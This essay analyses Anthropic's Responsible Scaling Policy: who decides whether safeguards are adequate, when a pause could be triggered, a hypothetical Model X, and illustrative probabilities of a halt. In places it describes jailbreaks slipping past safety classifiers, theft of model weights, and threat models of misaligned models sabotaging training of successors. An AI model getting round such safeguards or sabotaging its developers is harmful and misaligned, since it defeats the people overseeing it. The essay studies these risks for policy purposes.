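# Who judges Anthropic's safeguards adequate, and whether that judgement could ever lead to a pause

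## Anthropic's scaling policy and what a pause means in it

Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company's own models might pose, and no AI company had published a policy of this kind before. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar policies. The RSP uses "catastrophic" in a narrow sense, and the examples in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses lesser harms in other documents and has a separate framework for its legal duties, such as those under SB 53, California's AI safety statute.

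Until February 2026, the policy contained what many readers took for a promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic judged whether its measures were good enough. It has since removed the commitment, but its executives still judge whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether work on the model continues.

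Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, with smaller revisions (2.1 and 2.2) in March and May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and four revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, appears to be still in force at the end of November 2026. It may soon be replaced, as Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on a stock market filing.

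### Thresholds, safeguards and ASL-3

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company must have stricter protections in place. Under versions 1.0 to 2.2, the protections required at that point were the required safeguards.

Anthropic sets its threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For example, a model that only repeats textbook material would be of little help to someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to make a biological weapon but does not know how, while one that spots mistakes, answers follow-up questions and supplies the missing steps might help a great deal.

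Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it first activated in May 2025, to models of this kind. Separate AI models called classifiers check what the user types and what Claude writes back, and block dangerous content. Anthropic also hires testers and pays bounties to find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the protections, and it can exempt trusted users whose work the classifiers would otherwise obstruct. The remaining protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists the security controls it was planning as early as October 2024, including a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights.

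ASL-3 is meant to stop only some attackers. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, describes the standard for deployed models as mainly about chemical and biological attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. On the security side, version 2.2 widened an existing exclusion, so that ASL-3 no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state has compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices arises when large numbers of people get unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every kind of question than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal a model anyway. That seems defensible for the biology graduate, who would find a jailbreak much easier than stealing the model. But Anthropic itself decides which attackers ASL-3 must stop, and it shortened the list with this change, which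 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that it switched ASL-3 on. A conclusion that ASL-3 is adequate therefore covers only the attackers still on Anthropic's list.

Version 3.4 contains three further thresholds:

- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model could stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** "Misaligned" means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The concern is a system with enough access and enough capacity for subterfuge to carry out serious sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains its successors.
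- **Automated research and development.** For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

Anthropic's conclusion about whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds is a threshold finding. Its conclusion that its safeguards are good enough for a model is an adequacy finding. Both require judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these results do not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory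 trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in cases like this.

### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The RSO is the staff member who carries out the policy and decides how to interpret it where the wording is ambiguous. The Board of Directors approves changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects members of the Board and gives its view on policy changes. The Board and the LTBT usually learn of a decision about a model after Amodei and the RSO have made it.

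### What a pause can stop

A company can halt work on a model at several points, and the protection differs a good deal between them.

If Anthropic stops training, the more dangerous model does not exist, so nobody can misuse or steal it. If Anthropic has already trained the model but stops using it internally, the model no longer writes Anthropic's code or helps to build its successor, but its weights could still be stolen from the company's servers. If Anthropic only withholds release, customers cannot use the model but staff still do. Withholding release would remove most of the risk from the biology graduate, but it would not address a model that sabotages research inside the company.

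Anthropic's old commitment covered both training and deployment. The company promised to keep risks at an acceptable level, and it decided what counted as acceptable. Summaries of the commitment tend to be less precise. Semafor, reporting on the change in February 2026, described a "binary trigger" under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but the commitment never required certainty.

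News coverage still mixes the different senses of "pause". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced measures on release, training and internal use: the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones. Yet in the essay that contained the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with the measures if he means an open-ended stop to all AI development, as he probably does, but the word "pausing" alone does not make that clear.

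### The claim that Anthropic would have to find against itself

The case against the old policy is that Anthropic pauses only if it concludes that it has fallen short, using a test that it sets and applies itself.

The strongest form of the argument is that the commitment to pause could take effect only if Anthropic itself found both that a model was dangerous enough to need the required safeguards and that it lacked them. A favourable answer on either point was enough to carry on. Anthropic defined each threshold, chose what evidence would count, wrote the standard for the safeguards and decided whether it had met that standard. From version 2.0 of the policy onwards, it took comments from outside experts but still made the decision itself. It could also revise the standard between models, as it did in May 2025 when it changed how the standard treated insiders.

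Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own arguments for the rewrite was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since reaching one could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Where the tests leave room for doubt, honest people under commercial pressure could resolve each doubt in favour of going on, and a pause would never come. They could also resolve doubts in favour of caution, as Anthropic did when it adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution. That example is fairly weak, because Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost to its operations. Adding available protections in a doubtful case is a much smaller sacrifice than halting because the protections do not exist, so the example gives little indication of what Anthropic would have done without them.

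All of this describes versions 1.0 to 2.2. In version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pause rule, so in most circumstances finding its own safeguards inadequate would no longer oblige it to stop. Amodei and the RSO still make the judgement, but instead of deciding whether the required safeguards are in place, they now approve a Risk Report. Anthropic must publish this report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

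Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, because the old commitment had an escape clause. In version 1.0 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor. From version 2.0 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely and are less troubled by the change than others are, but they still expect it to make the deployment of models with unacceptable risks more likely. The blogger thezvi is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He adds that since the company can change the policy's contents at any time, "the central principle is trust". That was just as true of the earlier versions,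 and Anthropic removed the pause rule through the ordinary procedure for amending the policy.

Version 3.4 retains some narrower promises to delay, which apply only to models past the automated research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it has not yet matched their protections. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to judge whether the conditions are met.

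Outside these cases, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. When it issued version 3.1, it explained that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company without a policy would be. Amodei goes a little further in his November essay, writing that he believes AI can be built safely but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That decision would also depend on Anthropic's own judgement of its work.

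In an amendment to its share prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour, stronger internal testing for jailbreaks, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside party. The policy would require it to halt only if it also concluded that one of the two conditions about its competitors held.

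## Who decides each step between a dangerous capability and a pause

Suppose Anthropic has just finished training Model X and wants to release it in six weeks. It trained Model X with about five times the effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power) of the last model it tested in full. Model X passes nearly every quick test of biological knowledge, and a longer laboratory trial with novices gave an ambiguous result. About once a week, Anthropic's testers find a jailbreak that gets dangerous biology answers past the classifiers. The security team has not finished the system that will require several people to authorise access to the weights. Another team is about to start training a larger successor.

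Model X is imaginary, but versions 2.2 and 3.4 of the policy both contain rules that bear on each of these problems. The two versions lead to a halt at different points, and Amodei and the RSO make most of the decisions in both.

### Version 2.2: deciding whether the model is dangerous

Anthropic began with a quick check of whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, measured on tests in the risky domains, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, although the RSO could still order it. Model X is well over the compute threshold, so it gets the full assessment. If Anthropic had used only three times the compute, five months after the last assessment, it would not have been required to test whether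 the model could help someone make a weapon.

In the full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless someone made a surprising advance in techniques for improving finished models. They had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and try hard to draw those skills out. They tested a version without safety training, because that training can hide a model's abilities. They also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

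If staff could not show that Model X was safely below the threshold, Anthropic promised to treat it as though it had crossed, so the ambiguous laboratory trial should count against Model X. Staff set out their case in a Capability Report, and Amodei and the RSO decided whether it was good enough. But Anthropic put no numbers on phrases like "strong evidence" and "sufficiently far", so if they found the trial reassuring, they could have accepted the report and kept Model X under ASL-2, the weaker baseline protections.

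Neither decision would stop the model. If Amodei and the RSO accepted the report, Anthropic would continue under ASL-2. If they rejected it, Anthropic would have to upgrade to ASL-3 and check in parallel that the model did not need a stronger standard. The one small restraint at this stage applied when a model fell just short of a threshold. The RSO could then limit how far Anthropic scaled up its training until ASL-3 was in place.

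### Version 2.2: safeguards and their substitutes

If Amodei and the RSO treated Model X as past the biology threshold, staff had to write a Safeguards Report showing that the protections met ASL-3, and the same two people decided whether they did.

Release depended heavily on tests in which people attacked the system. The tests had to show that people with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would make them much more able to cause a catastrophe than they would be with other available tools. Anthropic did not specify how long testers should spend, how much access they should have or what result would count as a pass. It said a sensible pass mark would depend on factors such as how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak.

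The wording could support either passing or failing Model X if one jailbreak is found a week. Staff could argue that if paid experts need a week to find a jailbreak and Anthropic repairs it within a day, a biology graduate cannot extract information consistently. A critic could reply that the graduate needs a jailbreak to work for only one day.

The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights, and Anthropic expected meeting it to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The criteria also covered audits, but Anthropic could satisfy that part by developing plans for them. Model X would probably fail on security because the access system is unfinished, but even this is a matter of judgement, because ASL-3 mostly described the result security should achieve and left Anthropic to choose the controls.

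If Amodei and the RSO approved the safeguards and shared their decision with the Board and the LTBT, Anthropic could release Model X and train models beyond it. They had to renew the approval at least once a year. If they did not approve the safeguards, Anthropic promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling", but it had other options to try before a pause.

The main option was interim measures, which Amodei and the RSO could approve if they gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker or simpler to set up. With Model X, Anthropic might block all answers on dangerous biology or pass those questions to an older model. It might also move the weights to a dedicated, isolated network. The Board and the LTBT would receive the plan but did not have to approve it. Anthropic promised to act promptly, but it set no date by which the full safeguards had to replace the interim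 ones. If several substitutes were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

Allowing a substitute is more than a loophole, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may well be safer than one with a classifier that lets some harmful content through, and a customer who wants help with code would hardly notice the difference. But it is hard to judge whether a substitute gives "the same level of assurance" as a standard that has no pass mark, especially when one of the two judges runs the company that wants to release the model.

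If interim measures were also inadequate, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the failure was in security, it would delete the weights. Model X would finally stop at this point. Deletion would go further than a pause because Anthropic would have to train the model again. Anthropic expected to rarely need these stronger restrictions because it could use interim measures.

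### Version 2.2: when training had to stop

Anthropic set a stricter rule for Model X's successor. While Model X lacked the ASL-3 security it needed, the company would monitor any model in pretraining, the long first phase of training. If that model became at least as capable as Model X, Anthropic would pause its training until the company had put ASL-3 security in place and established that it was sufficient.

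The rule had no provision for interim measures. The unfinished access system could therefore delay the successor even if Anthropic had moved Model X's weights to an isolated network and released the model on schedule. The weekly jailbreaks would not delay it, because training could continue as long as Anthropic met the security standard. In version 2.2, this rule was the most direct way inadequate safeguards could lead to a pause. Anthropic also promised to prepare staff for such pauses and run exercises for them. For Model X, the pause might be fairly short, perhaps only as long as it took to finish the access system. Amodei and the RSO could also avoid it altogether by concluding that security already met the standard.

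A much longer halt was possible if Model X turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Version 2.2 had a higher biology threshold, for models that could bring a team of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 protections but had not yet written that standard. It had promised to do so before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold, and its provision for interim measures covered only ASL-3. On paper, a model at this level would therefore have had to wait until Anthropic had defined and built the protections.

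This never happened, at least according to Anthropic's own findings. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it acknowledged that a single company might not be able to achieve the protections planned for the higher levels. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it restructured the policy before its models reached those levels. This was more candid than writing an easy standard, but it also removed the rule most likely to force a long halt, and did so before Anthropic had to apply that rule.

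### Version 3.4: from passing a standard to weighing a risk

Anthropic no longer has to take each model through a fixed series of reports before release. Under version 3.4, each regular Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and a new model does not trigger a new report. If a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The schedule is looser for internal use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

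Staff could therefore be working with Model X for weeks before anyone outside saw an assessment of it. The next Risk Report would discuss whether the decision still appeared reasonable. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals, includes one under which the RSO "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a model before staff have finished auditing it for misaligned behaviour, as long as they complete the audit and seek approval again within a reasonable period. Anthropic retired that goal on 19 October 2026 while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November should leave more time for such checks, but it is not part of version 3.4.

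For the Risk Report, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Their feedback goes to Amodei and the RSO along with the draft. This improves on version 2.2, where feedback mostly served to refine future methods, although the two executives were likely to ask for it earlier on high-stakes questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the assessment of its own misalignment risks.

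Amodei and the RSO then make what section 3.4 of the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on the assessment and the plans that follow from it. An assessment can be adequate even when the safeguards it describes are not. Anthropic's specialists would have produced an excellent assessment if they accurately described Model X's jailbreaks and unfinished access system and concluded that the remaining risk was worrying.

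The next step should depend on the risk-benefit determination, the part of the report that weighs the model's benefits against its risks. Under version 2.2, Anthropic weighed benefits when it wrote the standards, and each model then had to meet those standards. Now Anthropic weighs the benefits again for each model. It might argue that Model X would speed up vaccine research and help defenders find flaws in software, and that these gains outweigh the danger from an occasional jailbreak. Version 3.4 sets no level of risk at which Amodei and the RSO must refuse, and it doesn't specify what happens if the benefits don't outweigh the risks, though presumably they would hold the model back.

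The August report illustrates these judgements. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models in the report have severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment. If they did, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is good enough, and the policy doesn't settle the question.

Anthropic still makes some fixed promises. For models past the lower biology threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, whatever its competitors do. If Model X's classifiers were weaker than that, Anthropic would be breaking its plan, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would then pause. When its practices depart from those described in a Risk Report, the policy lets it track and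 report the change, while trying hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Version 3.4 also lacks the old rule that an inconclusive assessment counts as crossing the threshold, though Anthropic says it has so far taken the cautious view in such cases.

### When two signatures are not enough

Suppose a competitor has already released a model that helps the biology graduate as much as Model X would. Anthropic could argue that withholding Model X would achieve little, because the graduate can use the other model. This is marginal risk analysis, the only kind of argument for which Amodei and the RSO may need someone else's approval.

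If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must add to its Risk Report a comparison of its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The Board and the LTBT must both approve the report only if the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision. Either could then refuse, which neither could do under the ordinary procedure for a Risk Report.

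Version 3.4 does not specify who decides when a role is "major". Amodei and the RSO could approve the report alone if Anthropic argued mainly that Model X's benefits outweighed its risks, but it would also need the Board and the LTBT if it based the case for the same release mainly on the competitor's model. That gives the company some incentive to emphasise benefits, even when the competitor's model is its real reason for the release.

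The promises to delay that depend on competitors would not affect Model X, because they apply only to models past the automated research threshold. Its problems would therefore lead to these outcomes:

| Problem | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot rule out the biology threshold | Anthropic must apply ASL-3; no halt yet | Anthropic gives its view of the threshold; no automatic halt |
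| Testers find a jailbreak every week | Interim measures; if they fail, Anthropic withdraws the model | Amodei and the RSO may hold the model back |
| The access system for the weights is unfinished | Isolated storage or, if that fails, deletion; the successor's training pauses once it matches Model X | Amodei and the RSO may delay release or training |
| A competitor's model is just as dangerous | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards | The Board or the LTBT can refuse approval if this argument plays a major role |

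### The "strong argument" Anthropic recommends

Version 3.4 contains a demanding safety standard, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry. At each capability threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. For a model like X, the argument should show that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot get around the protections reliably and for long. A model with a new jailbreak every week might well fail to meet this standard.

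At the higher thresholds, the argument has to cover much stronger attackers. Anthropic expects this would mean security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. In version 2.2, Anthropic had presented comparable security as a requirement for itself.

Anthropic now writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations. It expects to meet the one for models like X but does not guarantee that it will. If it fell short, it would discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report, but the recommendation alone would not oblige it to stop.

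Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build protections while others continued with weaker ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This seems a serious argument against a long halt at the higher thresholds, where a single company may be unable to build the protections. It is much less persuasive for Model X, which might need only a few weeks of work on its classifiers and access controls. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it found ASL-3 practical and still commits to it unilaterally.

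Williams and Freund largely accept the reasoning about competitors but think that Anthropic could have bound itself further without giving up much. Among other things, they suggest requiring the Board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level. Two executives could then no longer decide by themselves whether to release Model X, whichever argument they used.

Anthropic does not claim to be the best judge of whether an argument is strong, and it warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which of them must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Governments could arrange this through national regulation. Anthropic suggests that, in the meantime, auditors or standards bodies might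 review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could release Model X without the agreement of any of these outside parties.

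## Does judging its own safeguards make a halt unlikely?

Anthropic might still hold Model X back of its own accord. The claim that a company judging its own safeguards will hardly ever halt rests on five premises:

1. Anthropic halts only after it makes several findings against itself.
2. The evidence usually leaves room to decide each finding either way.
3. The people who decide bear a larger share of the cost of a pause than of the harm it would prevent.
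4. People in that position tend to resolve doubts in favour of carrying on.
5. Nobody else corrects them in time.

The argument best fits versions 1.0 to 2.2 of the policy, because only they had a general rule that could force a halt. If all five premises hold, Anthropic would rarely have halted under those versions, even when its safeguards were inadequate.

### How many findings a halt needs

Suppose version 2.2 applies to Model X, whose safeguards really are inadequate. The following probabilities are illustrative, not measured. Anthropic has a 0.7 chance of finding that Model X has crossed the biology threshold. If it does, it has a 0.5 chance of judging the safeguards inadequate. If it judges them inadequate, it has a 0.3 chance of judging interim measures insufficient too, and then a 0.8 chance of leaving the rule unchanged. The chance of a halt is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.084, or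 about one in twelve.

| What Anthropic does | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that Model X is below the threshold | 1 − 0.7 | 0.300 |
| Finds it above the threshold but judges the safeguards adequate | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.350 |
| Relies on interim measures | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Revises the rule | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.021 |
| Halts | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.084 |

In 65% of cases Anthropic carries on because it never concludes that anything is wrong. In another 24.5% it sees the problem and uses a substitute. Some of those substitutes would work, making a halt unnecessary, so the 8.4% understates how often Anthropic deals with the danger.

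Revising the rule looks almost irrelevant here, at 2%, partly because the illustration puts it last. Anthropic dropped the rule before it had to apply it at the higher thresholds, and a company that changes the rule early never reaches the other findings.

Splitting any event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. If each of the four chances were 0.9, Anthropic would halt about 66% of the time. The later chances might also be higher than the illustration assumes, because Anthropic has already made two expensive findings against itself, which shows some willingness to make a third. Version 2.2 also had a shorter route to a halt in training, since the rule about Model X's successor did not provide for interim measures. Without the interim-measures step, the chance is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, more than three times as high, although only a failure of security could trigger a halt by this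 route.

So the first premise is correct about version 2.2, but how much that lowers the chance of a halt depends on how honestly and accurately Anthropic makes each finding.

### How much the evidence leaves open

Anthropic's own statements support the second premise. In February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. It added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

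That was a sensible precaution, but the finding still went in Anthropic's favour. Although doubt should have counted against the model under version 2.2, a partly subjective assessment was enough to clear it. thezvi concludes from the Opus 4.6 decision that Anthropic already mostly went ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

Anthropic staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, recalls that some colleagues thought a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the looser one without some of the controls it worked hardest on, such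 as limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Two honest employees could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same controls. Anthropic settled the question in favour of the looser reading when it rewrote the footnote in May 2025.

### Who pays for a pause and who bears the harm

Even a decision-maker who reads the evidence perfectly may set the wrong threshold for a halt. Suppose a pause costs *C*, a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and the chance of catastrophe without a pause is *p*. Pausing is worthwhile when the expected loss, *pL*, is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

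Suppose a pause would cause a loss of 1 and a catastrophe a loss of 100. The bar for pausing is then a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the decider bears the whole loss from a pause but only 10 of the 100 from a catastrophe, its bar rises to 10%. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, it carries on even if it is honest and reads its tests correctly, although everyone taken together would be better off with a pause.

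The bar depends on how the decider's share of the harm from a catastrophe compares with its share of the harm from a pause. If it bore a tenth of each, its bar would go back to 1%. This is possible in principle, because a pause also harms other people. If Model X really would speed up vaccine research, the delay would hurt patients as well as Anthropic. Executives could also die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, and people who care about strangers will count more than their own losses.

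Still, the third premise seems likely to hold for a company. Anthropic can lose at most everything it owns, while a pandemic could kill millions of people who have no stake in it. Commercial pressure probably widens the gap now that Anthropic has shareholders who expect growth. But the one recent example fits this view poorly, since WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

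The illustration also assumes that a pause would prevent the loss. If competitors would cause the same catastrophe half the time anyway, a pause would prevent only 50 of the 100, and even a completely public-spirited decider should set the bar at 2%. If a pause prevented only 5, the bar would be 20%. A company that keeps going for this reason isn't necessarily favouring itself, though it may be wrong about its competitors.

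### Whether doubts go in Anthropic's favour

Karnofsky gives the most direct evidence for the fourth premise. He describes great pressure to conclude that models lacked the higher levels of dangerous ability and that safeguards were on track. Staff knew that finding a model had crossed the upper biology threshold, or the threshold for greatly accelerated AI research, could badly damage the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it.

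He is married to Anthropic's president, so his verdict on the company's decisions is worth less than an outsider's would be. His account of the pressure is more persuasive because it does not flatter Anthropic, though it also supported his argument for rewriting the policy.

In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the letter of its rules in a small number of cases. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was as far below the threshold as the policy required. Anthropic concluded that these lapses all posed minimal risk.

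Anthropic may well have been right that the breaches were harmless. A three-day delay hardly matters, and a company determined to hide its failings would not have published the list. But Anthropic both identified the breaches and judged their harm itself, and it responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval from three months to six. It said this would prevent rushed work, which is a reasonable explanation, but a company that found the old deadline inconvenient would say the same thing.

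Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in a doubtful case and, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, has since postponed some launches because it thought its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. These decisions show that Anthropic does sometimes rule against itself, though it may do so too rarely.

The fifth premise was strongest for interim measures. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on version 2.0, notes that interim measures lacked some of the review steps that applied to findings about thresholds and safeguards. In the illustration, they are also where Anthropic is least likely to find against itself. The decision that could most easily replace a halt was therefore subject to the least demanding review.

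### Predictions that Anthropic would not pause

Some AI safety researchers predicted well before version 3.0 that Anthropic would not pause to wait for good enough safeguards. They were mainly thinking of future systems that outperform top human experts at almost everything. To show that the risk from such a system was very low, a company would need security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states and strong evidence that the system was not secretly working against its developers. One forecast put leading companies' chance of managing this at less than 20% if the systems arrived within four years.

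Waiting for that evidence might take many years, and a company that waited alone would no longer be a leading developer. Under the same forecast, companies would carry on even if they believed they were adding a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year, though some would stop if their leaders persistently put the risk above 50%.

This prediction doesn't depend on Anthropic deceiving itself. Some people who made it thought that a relatively careful company *shouldn't* pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from less careful companies. Karnofsky largely shares the prediction and doesn't expect any leading company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" in remarks that thezvi quotes.

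The February 2026 rewrite fits the prediction fairly well. Anthropic's recent delays fit it less well, but a delay of weeks is weak evidence about whether the company would stop for years.

If competition is the real obstacle to a halt, having someone else judge the safeguards would help less than the argument about self-judgement suggests. An honest outsider might find them inadequate, and Anthropic might agree and carry on anyway. A company that is fooling itself will publish findings that its safeguards are adequate, while one that feels trapped by its competitors will admit that they are not and explain why it is continuing. Version 3.4 allows such an admission, so future Risk Reports may help show whether the obstacle is self-deception or competition.

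### Good reasons why halts might be rare

A pause rule can succeed without causing a pause, because staff who know that a model cannot be released without certain protections have a strong reason to finish them before the model is ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

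Karnofsky says this is roughly what happened with jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that guard against weapons questions largely because the policy required robustness. Other teams then had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and make sure partners who sell access to Claude ran them too. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, although he is unsure whether it was worth so much effort.

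This is a good reply to anyone who treats a low number of halts as proof of bias. If the biology graduate cannot get useful answers out of Claude because Anthropic built its classifiers in time, the rule has worked. However, Karnofsky thinks most of the effect came from a public goal that leaders supported, rather than from the threat of a halt, because colleagues resisted anyone who endangered that goal. The Roadmap of published goals introduced in version 3.0 might achieve much the same. The reply is also weak when staff cannot build the protections in time, which is when a halt would matter most.

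Anthropic also knows its own systems better than anyone else. Its staff can test models without their safety training, read internal logs, and learn that a control has failed on the day it happens. An outsider with a few weeks and limited access could easily judge Model X safer or more dangerous than it is. This is a reason for Anthropic's staff to gather and explain the evidence. It does not show that Anthropic should also make the final decision, because the people who know most about a risk may also have the strongest reason to understate it.

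### Karnofsky's case for a less rigid policy

Karnofsky's third reply is that strict rules can make safety work worse. He thinks a policy should reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden it places on the business. A burdensome rule that achieves little will take up the time of the people who care most about safety, encourage others to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and eventually make the whole idea unpopular.

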